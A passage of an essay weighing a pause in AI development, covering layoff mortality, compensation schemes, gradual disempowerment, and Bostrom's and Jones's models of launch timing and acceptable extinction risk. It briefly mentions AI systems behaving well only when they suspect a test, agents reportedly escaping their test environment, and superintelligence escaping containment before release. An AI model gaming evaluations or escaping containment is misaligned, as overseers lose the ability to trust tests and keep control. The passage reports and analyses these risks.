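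Unhealthy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make layoffs look deadlier than they are. Studying mass layoffs reduces this problem, because a firm in trouble also dismisses healthy workers. Studying plant closures reduces it further. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie, in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009), followed workers from every Swedish establishment that closed in 1987 or 1988. Men's death rate rose by 44% over the first four years, with no lasting effect. Women's overall death rate did not rise, although suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled among both sexes. In the Netherlands, Hans Bloemen, Stefan Hochguertel and Jochem Zweerink (2018) found that a sudden closure raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points.

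Suppose, then, that AI costs one million long-serving employees their jobs. A rough estimate of the deaths needs four assumptions:

1. Without the layoffs, 0.4% of these people would die each year, about the American rate for ages 45 to 54.
2. Their death rate is 75% higher in the first year, the middle of the Pennsylvanian range.
3. It is 12.5% higher in each of the next 19 years, the middle of the later range.
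4. Losing a job to AI affects people as those Pennsylvanian layoffs did.

The extra deaths are then

first year: 1,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.75 = 3,000

next 19 years: 1,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.125 × 19 = 9,500

or 12,500 in total. Over the first five years the sum gives 5,000, close to the 6,000 that the Dutch estimate implies. It leaves out the rise in death rates as people age, which would increase the total. On the other hand, if half the workers are women and their death rate does not change, as in Sweden, the total falls to 6,250.

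Applying the same rate to McKinsey's 11 million workers gives about 137,500 deaths over twenty years, with a range of 75,000 to 200,000. That is probably too high, because many of those workers would change occupation without being unemployed, and AI is only one of the trends behind McKinsey's estimate. If the rest of the world lost jobs and lives at the same rate per person, the worldwide total would be about 3.2 million deaths. This is a third of the 9.6 million expected deaths implied by the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% risk, and less than a hundredth of the 400 million implied by a 5% risk.

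The weakest assumption is the one about how people respond to losing a job to AI. The men in Pennsylvania lost jobs they had held for years, whereas the people most affected so far are 23-year-olds who were never hired. We can learn little about the health of these young people from studies of laid-off workers. A pause also would not prevent all the deaths in the total, because if the same layoffs came two years later, most of the deaths would come later too.

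### Whether compensation could replace a pause

One premise of the argument for a pause, that the harm would be irreversible, is mostly false for lost jobs. An unemployed accountant can find other work, and a government can replace her income in the meantime. It could offer wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one, and fund it with a tax on AI profits. It could also slow the adoption of AI in particular industries, an approach economists have studied as a way to learn about harms before they spread. Societies have not usually stopped developing technologies that threatened jobs, such as the automatic exchanges that replaced most telephone operators.

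A pause in training would also be a poor way to protect jobs. Employers cut back on hiring young people while using AI systems that were already on sale, and they could keep using those systems during a pause. People concerned mainly about employment should therefore care more about how firms use AI than about what laboratories build.

The French Treasury prefers to encourage AI adoption and support the workers who have to change occupation. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three American presidents, who would put full employment ahead of cash payments. He wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

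Workers have good reason to doubt that the money will arrive. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. AI might pass that test easily and still leave millions of people poorer. Since 1962, the United States has had a program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, but it stopped accepting new applicants in July 2022 because Congress had let its authorization lapse. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million from partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Divided among the 11 million workers in McKinsey's figure, $500 million comes to about $45 each. Although the group is only running pilot programs in four states, nobody has yet committed money on the scale of the problem.

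This objection is a better reason to put a condition on release than to halt development. A legislature could require companies to pay into a compensation fund before they sell systems that replace workers, just as some governments require mining companies to set aside cleanup money before they dig.

Money may not replace everything a job provides. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books than before, though they had far more time to read. Jahoda later argued that work also gives people routine, social contact, status and a shared purpose. The Swedish deaths are further evidence, since they occurred despite generous unemployment benefits. In Pennsylvania, however, the men who lost the most earnings also had the largest increases in mortality, so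 money probably helps a good deal.

The importance of work is a reason to prefer Sperling's jobs to cash, but it still doesn't require a halt. His plan does depend on people having useful work that they do better than AI, or that others want a person to do. If AI eventually became better at nearly everything, a government could create jobs only by reserving tasks for people, who might find little purpose in work that everyone knew a machine could do better.

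For young people, some of the loss may be permanent. Someone who never gets a junior position cannot gain the experience that senior positions require, and compensation paid at 25 will not give her the skills she would have had at 40. Paid training places could make up for this, but only if employers or the state start offering them before a generation has missed out on that experience.

### Losing influence without a takeover

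Compensation also depends on people having enough power to demand it. Gina Raimondo, who runs RAISE US, told Boak that she fears a level of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a more lasting danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose their influence over the institutions they live under without any AI system seizing power.

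Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work, a government could get its revenue by taxing a few AI companies, and it would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Some states that live on oil revenue already neglect their citizens in this way. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster competitors run by AI. Culture could change too if AI systems produced most of what people read and gave them most of their advice.

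Each change would make the others harder to reverse. Wealthy AI companies could pay for lobbying and favorable media, and governments that depended on those companies would be reluctant to regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a "single transformative advance" in AI.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows how the two kinds of displacement could together lead to catastrophe. In its model, widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Much of its suggested remedy is to manage how society adopts AI after it is developed and to make sure people's needs are met.

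*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because a slow decline gives people time to intervene. People who lost their jobs could still elect a government that taxed or restricted AI. Pensioners do hardly any paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

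But pensioners live in states that still depend on human workers, officials and soldiers. A ruler with AI soldiers and police might be able to stay in office after losing an election. Kulveit's mechanism is plausible, but it depends on a chain of predictions about how institutions would behave, and nobody knows how far those institutions would drift before voters reacted.

If the drift went far enough, it could be irreversible enough to meet the premises of the argument for a pause. But a pause that ended once developers had solved alignment would not prevent it. The interests of AI systems' owners might differ from those of citizens as a whole, so citizens could lose their influence even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call for research, international coordination, regulation and limits on the growth of AI's influence, all of which could happen without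 pausing development.

The best justification for a pause here is that people can most easily win legal protections while employers and governments still need their work. A threat to strike has no force once nobody needs the workers. Delaying the deployment of systems that could replace most workers would therefore be valuable if legislatures used the time to pass those protections. For example, they could give every citizen a share in AI profits and require that humans command the police and the army. If legislatures passed nothing, people would keep their leverage during the delay but begin to lose it as soon as deployment resumed.

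## What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 31 million in six months. If advanced AI leads to treatments that prevent most deaths, and a pause delays those treatments by six months, tens of millions of people will die who would otherwise have lived, and anyone who says that the benefits of AI can wait has to explain why the delay is justified despite those deaths.

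Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this cost in detail. Counting only people alive now, he asks which launch date for superintelligence would give them the longest and best lives. This surprised some of his readers, because his figure of 10^16 future lives is among the best-known arguments for caution. But Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already considered whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence.

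### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her, but without it she runs a small risk of death every day, and the risk adds up. Critics of AI companies often compare them instead to people playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Bostrom thinks that comparison is wrong because a roulette player who puts the gun down goes on living. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since without it everyone now alive will die of something else.

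His first model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. A person with that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

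(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom calls his lifespan estimate of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections, though nobody has yet reversed aging in a human. He gave an interview to the investment firm a16z in November 2026, and that month IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported his estimate as 1,200 to 1,400 years and noted that it was theoretical.

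If AI cured some diseases but left aging alone, it might add only 20 years of life. The condition would then be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

These limits concern averages, which can hide how unevenly the benefits are shared. Suppose the new medicine reached only a tenth of the population and did nothing for anyone else. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, so launching would raise the average at any risk up to 77%, even though nine in ten people would be risking their lives without benefiting. Bostrom says the first model shows only that life expectancy would rise at a 97% risk, not that such a risk is acceptable.

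The blogger Nicholas Decker goes further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes extinction as "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen" and argues that it deserves no special fear. But if it hardly matters when people die, there is also little reason to want AI medicine, which only delays death. Even someone with a 0.07% yearly risk of death dies eventually. Bostrom avoids this problem by counting years of life, so that a death at 30 is a much greater loss than a death at 90.

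The argument that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence counts against never building it, but most calls for a pause would allow it eventually. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) tries to extend the argument to temporary pauses by predicting that investors would lose enthusiasm during a pause and not come back, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress. If that happened, a one-year pause could delay superintelligence by far more than a year.

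### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons have improved the technique. Bostrom's second model is about this choice. It uses a *hazard*, the chance per year that a person who is still alive will die. The hazard is m0 = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful launch.

Launching today would kill everyone with probability p0, but each year of safety research removes a fraction g of whatever risk remains. Writing r = −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p0·e^(−r·t). The number of years a person can expect to live if the launch comes after t years is then

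E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

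Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. With an initial risk of 20%,

t* = 9.49 × ln(0.2 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243) ≈ 0.67 years,

or about 8 months. With an initial risk of 50%, the same sum gives 9.4 years. In the second case, launching today would give people 700 more years on average and waiting would give them 910, even though about a fifth of them would die during the wait.

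Both launches happen at the same level of risk, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), which is about 19%. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but this gain would be cancelled out because about 2% of people would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch. Bostrom objects to the comparison with Russian roulette, but a 19% risk is slightly higher than the one-in-six risk of pulling the trigger once.

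The table applies his formulas to other rates of progress.

| Risk removed each year (g) | Launch when risk falls to | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% | Best delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

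Long delays are best when the danger is high and safety research is fairly slow. A short wait removes most of the risk if research is very fast, while very slow research achieves too little to justify waiting. If research reduced the remaining risk by 1% a year, a decade's wait would lower a 50% risk of extinction only to 45%, and 22% of people would die in the meantime. Under the formula, launching immediately would be better in that case.

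The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on g, which nobody knows how to measure. It also depends on how people use the time. If a pause stopped safety research along with other AI work, g would be zero, and waiting would be better in the model only if the risk were above 97%.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The calculation so far values a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years people could expect with superintelligence are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the life they would have without it is worth 18. The gain from superintelligence is then much smaller, so it is worth waiting longer to make the launch safer.

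Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favors launching sooner. But with the 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress, even an infinitely good future would raise the risk level at which to launch to only 34%, because people who want to reach that future also want the launch to succeed.

Bostrom also allows for *risk aversion*, meaning that extra years are valued less and less as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. In his main version, x years (discounted and adjusted for quality) are worth x^0.74, so doubling them makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, which is not enough to justify a 50% risk of death. Researchers estimated exponents like this from choices about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether they hold for lives lasting centuries.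 The results of economist Charles Jones's model of AI and growth also depend heavily on how quickly extra gains lose their value.

With 10% yearly progress, adding these changes one at a time gives the following delays.

| What the model counts | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
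| And life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

As Bostrom says, none of these changes lengthens the delay from years to many decades. But on every line of the table, someone who thinks the risk is 50%, as Irving does, should want to wait at least six years. People who cite the paper to argue for going faster seldom mention this.

### Who gains from an early launch

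The old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting. People whose lives are miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Many ethicists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as *prioritarianism*, and Bostrom argues that this view favors launching sooner. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

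A prioritarian could reply that someone who dies at 30 is worse off than someone who dies at 85, and that people in their eighties have already had a full life. If years beyond about 70 added little, the best launch date would be much later, because a failed launch would mainly harm the young. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue old age, since it now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that they would want another thousand years or would risk their grandchildren's lives to get them.

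An old woman might prefer a later AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out, but they do so only if both sides would make equal sacrifices. Many grandparents would refuse to put a child at great risk in return for extra years of their own.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may not proceed at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until a superintelligent one exists. They can then examine it directly, test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, then slower gains as researchers use up the easier ideas.

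In his scenarios, the yearly reduction in risk is 70% during the initial burst, then 25%, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%. If the burst lasts three months and the next stage lasts a year, an initial risk of 20% would fall to about 15% after the burst and 11% after the next stage. Progress would then slow to 5% a year, and at that rate launching is optimal in the basic timing model at any risk below 32%. The best pause would therefore last about 15 months. It would last just as long if the initial risk were 50%, but the launch would then have a 28% chance of killing everyone.

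Bostrom's fuller version, with discounting and risk aversion, also often favors a pause of months or a few years once the capability exists. In many scenarios he finds it best to speed up the work before that point, so that the rapid safety progress starts sooner. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause is close to the checkpoint before release that the precautionary argument supports most easily, but speeding up the earlier work is the opposite of halting development now.

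Researchers could do better on average by using test results to decide when to launch an AI system than by choosing a date in advance. Bostrom imagines researchers who start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, their average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. They can then launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing.

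Real tests may be much less informative. A dangerous system that recognized a test could pass it by behaving well until launch, and Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was in a test. Testing also helps only if developers act when a system fails.

A more serious weakness is that Bostrom's models place all the risk of disaster at launch, and assume that researchers can safely keep a superintelligent system in a laboratory for months while they study it and put it to work. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment were far weaker than such a system. If a system could escape before its release, the most dangerous period might start as soon as it existed, and hurrying to build it would give researchers less time to prepare. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects his reasoning to apply to more gradual cases too. It probably does if developers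 can contain the system, but if they can't, the pause would have to come before they finished building it.

Bostrom is also wary of pauses in practice and lists many ways one could backfire, such as by moving the work into secret programs.

### The death rate in the model

The 2.5% annual risk of death would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.78%. The figures differ because Bostrom treats the risk as the same every year, whereas most people with 40 years left have a low risk now and a much higher one later.

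The harm from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. If the formula uses an annual death rate of 0.78% and 10% yearly progress, the level of risk at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best delay from an initial risk of 20% grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive would age during the wait and die at a higher rate, but it would still be more than five years.

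For healthy young people the change is even greater. By assumption, a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a 20-year-old already has that rate, so launching this year instead of next would not lengthen his life. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year should accept a launch at a risk of about 32%. Bostrom acknowledges that people of different ages have different interests here, but using a single hazard of 2.5% overstates the harm of delay for most people now alive.

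The results depend more on whether AI defeats aging at all than on the exact figure of 1,400 years. In the original timing model, replacing that figure with a million years raises the 19% level by less than one percentage point. But if AI added only 20 years of life, the level would be about 6%, and the best delays from 20% and 50% would be about 11 and 20 years, respectively.

### Whether narrower AI could supply the cures

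If Ralston is right that specialized systems can do much of the medical work, people could wait for superintelligence without giving up the cures. If those systems raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, the best delay would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years, assuming an initial risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress.

Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive could still expect to see it. This would hold even before the treatments existed, because people could plan around them once they expected them. However, slower ageing lengthens the justified delay much less with a 3% discount rate and a better life to look forward to, since people still have a reason to want that life soon.

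He doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But superintelligence would face the same obstacles, and in his models everyone's death rate falls on the day it launches, so he holds narrower AI to a stricter standard. A superintelligent system might speed up trials by predicting which drugs will fail, but it could not finish a ten-year study of side effects in one year. Allowing ten years for the treatments to reach people hardly changes the best launch date.

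The paper works out what would happen if medicine improved without superintelligence, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. This is a large omission, because such improvement could add years or decades to the best delay. How much patients lose also depends heavily on what is paused. Biologists could keep using existing systems during a pause in training larger ones, whereas a ban on using advanced AI would delay treatments that existing systems could help develop.

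Some critics suggest freezing the bodies or brains of people who die during the wait, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that present methods already preserve enough for later revival, but hardly anyone uses them. He considers faster progress in longevity medicine more promising. AI might help with that even before superintelligence, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come late.

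### What existing people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for rushing abhorrent, although at 58 he would lose more from a delay than most people. He objects that Bostrom's paper excludes future generations, even though many people alive today care about them. He also says that the paper counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences, and that it never mentions consent.

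The objection about preferences is the hardest to answer within Bostrom's own framework. A person-affecting view restricts whose good counts, but those people may want humanity to continue after them, as Scheffler's asteroid example suggests. Häggström thinks most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't agree even to 1%. Decker believes everyone would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Neither cites a survey. People accept small risks to themselves for small pleasures every day, but they seldom accept such risks on behalf of everyone they know.

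Even a modest concern for later generations supports a longer delay. If the initial risk is 50% and falls 10% a year, the original model gives a best delay of 9.4 years and a life expectancy of 910 years. If people would give up a tenth of those 910 years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait 19.6 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Bostrom has replied to critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one component of a more complex ethics, and says that philosophers often make progress by working out one component at a time. He worked out the impersonal view in earlier papers, and noted in one of them that very long delays could be right if they lowered the risk of extinction. He also argues that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than all possible future people equally.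 The paper says that its analysis does not "on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste without having to defend haste. This is an unfair description of the models, whose assumptions are explicit and whose results often favor waiting, but it is a reasonable complaint about the abstract, which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification. Unlike developing superintelligence, surgery endangers only one patient, who has agreed to it, and her children live on if she dies.

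Counting only expected years also leaves out how the deaths come about. In a footnote, Bostrom says the catastrophe probability could instead stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. By this measure, launching at a 19% risk of extinction is no worse than a launch certain to kill 1.5 billion people and give everyone else 1,400 years of life. Most people would call the second launch mass murder, although it would leave billions of survivors and the first might leave none.

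Bostrom has replied that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The first reply is plausible, but it relies on a moral distinction that his models do not include. The second is less persuasive, because if the survivors died too, the outcome would be more equal but no better for anyone.

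## How large a risk economic growth could justify

Bostrom's models count the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Many people who oppose a pause expect a more ordinary benefit, that AI will make everyone much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction that gain could justify.

He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. When the AI is shut off, the danger ends and people keep their new wealth.

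### When to stop

Write c for a person's yearly consumption, u(c) for the well-being, or *utility*, she gets from it, g for the growth rate and δ for the yearly risk. After T years of AI, consumption has grown from c0 to c0·e^(gT), and humanity is still alive with probability e^(−δT). Jones gives death a utility of zero. He also treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Society should then choose the T that maximizes

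e^(−δT) × u(c0·e^(gT)).

One more year of AI puts everything people have at risk with probability δ, an expected loss of δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit adds u′(c) to well-being. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones puts at about 6 for the United States today. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, and Jones takes average consumption to be about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Since 6 is less than 10, society should start running AI and continue until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

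How long it takes for the value of a year of life to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption counts as 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption. This reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, which means consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance that everyone dies in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

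Economists measure risk aversion with a number called γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility, and they often assume a higher value. With a γ of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value is again 6 today, but it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a γ of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

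### How one answer becomes "never"

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss from even the first year of AI would exceed the gain. Society should therefore never switch it on, whichever of the three values of γ is right.

The best number of years falls gradually as the yearly risk rises. Under logarithmic utility it is (g/δ − 6) ÷ g, which gives 40 years for a yearly risk of 1%, 20 years for 1.25%, about 7 years for 1.5%, and none from 1.67% upwards. But only two-thirds of a percentage point separates a forty-year boom from a permanent ban, and nobody can estimate the yearly risk that precisely. Jones says his own two values are "completely made up".

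The other inputs matter as much. In later work Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would lower the value of a year of life from 6 to about 4.5. Under logarithmic utility, a society facing a 2% yearly risk should then run AI for about five years, at a total risk of 10%, instead of not running it at all.

Slower growth has the opposite effect. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4% to 5% a more reasonable expectation. Dividing that by a 1% risk gives 4 to 5, so with the value of life at 6, the answer is "never" even at the lower risk. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article on AI and the economy, is also cautious about the timing. He thinks growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly everything, but that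 the tasks people still do will hold it back, perhaps for decades. (Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 2026, after he wrote these papers.)

The answer should also depend on a person's income. If γ is 2, the formula values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption for someone who consumes half the American average. Even at a 2% yearly risk, she would want AI to run for about five years if she shared fully in the growth. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports Jones's view that poorer countries might accept more risk than rich ones for this reason. He also suspects that the entrepreneurs building AI tolerate more risk than the average person.

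### A single gamble

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with one gamble at launch. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. People die at a rate of 1% a year, and Jones discounts future well-being by another 1%. With a γ of 2, the value of the future is

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7.

The first term in each line is what people would have if they always enjoyed the maximum utility of 7. The second term subtracts the amount by which they fall short of that maximum, which shrinks faster when consumption grows faster. Launching is worthwhile if (1 − risk) × 341.7 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

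The same method gives Jones's other limits. He uses a γ of 1.01 to stand for logarithmic utility.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), summarize the acceptable risks as 33% under logarithmic utility, "2% or less" with a γ of 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves mortality. The "2% or less" figure is right for a γ of 3 but too low for a γ of 2.

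Unfortunately, the limit changes fastest between the first two rows, where people's actual γ probably lies. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) gives about 1.5 as the measured value of γ. With that value, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10%, the same as Nanda's minimum estimate of the danger. If growth were 5% instead of 10%, the limit would fall from 35% to about 17% in the top row and from 4.9% to 3.2% in the middle row.

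### Why longer lives count for more than goods

With a γ of 2, nobody's utility can exceed 7, and the average American already has 6. Doubling her consumption would raise her utility to 6.5, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 6.9. Even infinite consumption could make her life only a sixth better, and ordinary growth would eventually bring most of that improvement.

Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, this makes the future worth about a third more (7/0.015 versus 7/0.02). A person could then accept a 25% chance of losing that entire future and be no worse off on average (4/3 × 3/4 = 1).

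Jones describes lower mortality and the risk of extinction as "in the same units". A person who might die of cancer or be killed by AI cares about her total chance of dying, so a treatment that removes the risk from cancer can directly offset the risk from AI.

His formula also gives the risk that each benefit would justify on its own. With a γ of 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of 4.9%, while a halved death rate with ordinary 2% growth justifies about 26%. Adding the faster growth raises this only to 29%. Unless people's risk aversion is close to logarithmic, the economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on the medical benefit. As with Bostrom's argument, one can reply that if narrower AI systems could supply most of the cures, people would be risking extinction mainly for more goods.

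### Spending before pausing

In the analysis so far, society can only accept the risk or refuse it. If spending money can reduce the risk, society has a third option, which Jones examined in the 2025 paper that the slides accompany.

Jones starts from the same value of life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that value could justify spending around 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, depending on how well the spending works. In the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their activity. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

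His basic case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with random ones, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*. Each run drew the following values, with every value in a range equally likely:

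- a risk of extinction between 0% and 2%
- a removable share between 0% and 100%
- an effectiveness between 0% and 99%, meaning the part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate
- a value of life between $5 million and $15 million
- a period of danger between 5 and 20 years.

Across the runs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was low or spending was ineffective. In the basic case, for example, the best level would be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. These figures give no weight to future generations. When Jones gave them a modest weight, the average rose to 18.4%.

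The 8% is an average over guesses, and the guess about how well safety spending works has the least evidence behind it. Jones ends his slides by asking what evidence there is that it works. For the United States, 8% of GDP is more than $2 trillion a year, and it's hard to see how safety researchers could use that much well at short notice. The more useful finding is that spending heavily is worthwhile across a wide range of assumptions, even for people who care only about themselves.

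Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, so he does not compare spending on safety with a pause. Together, though, his papers suggest that a risk can justify heavy spending even when it is far too small to justify a pause. A 1% risk is below every limit in the table, so society should go ahead, but in his basic case it should also spend almost a sixth of its income on safety.

Suppose the risk is 10%, γ is 2, and AI brings growth but not longer lives. The risk is then about twice the acceptable 4.9%. If spending could remove 80% of it, a 2% risk would remain and society could go ahead with AI. If spending could remove only half, the remaining 5% would still be slightly too high, and society should not go ahead.

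This supports paying for safety first only if the spending improves safety before the danger arrives. If researchers need several years to develop better methods, a pause may give them that time. A company that would bear only a small part of the harm from extinction also has little reason to spend enough on preventing it. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

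It could be reasonable to accept slower AI development in exchange for guardrails. Wolfers (2026) argues in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* that Americans should get more comfortable with losing the money they have invested in AI if guardrails slow it down. The investment is enormous, but Wolfers says it amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth over the medium term.

### The Faust parameter

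A person can also state the risk she would accept without deriving it from a utility function. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called this number the *Faust parameter*, after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. He defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everybody could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

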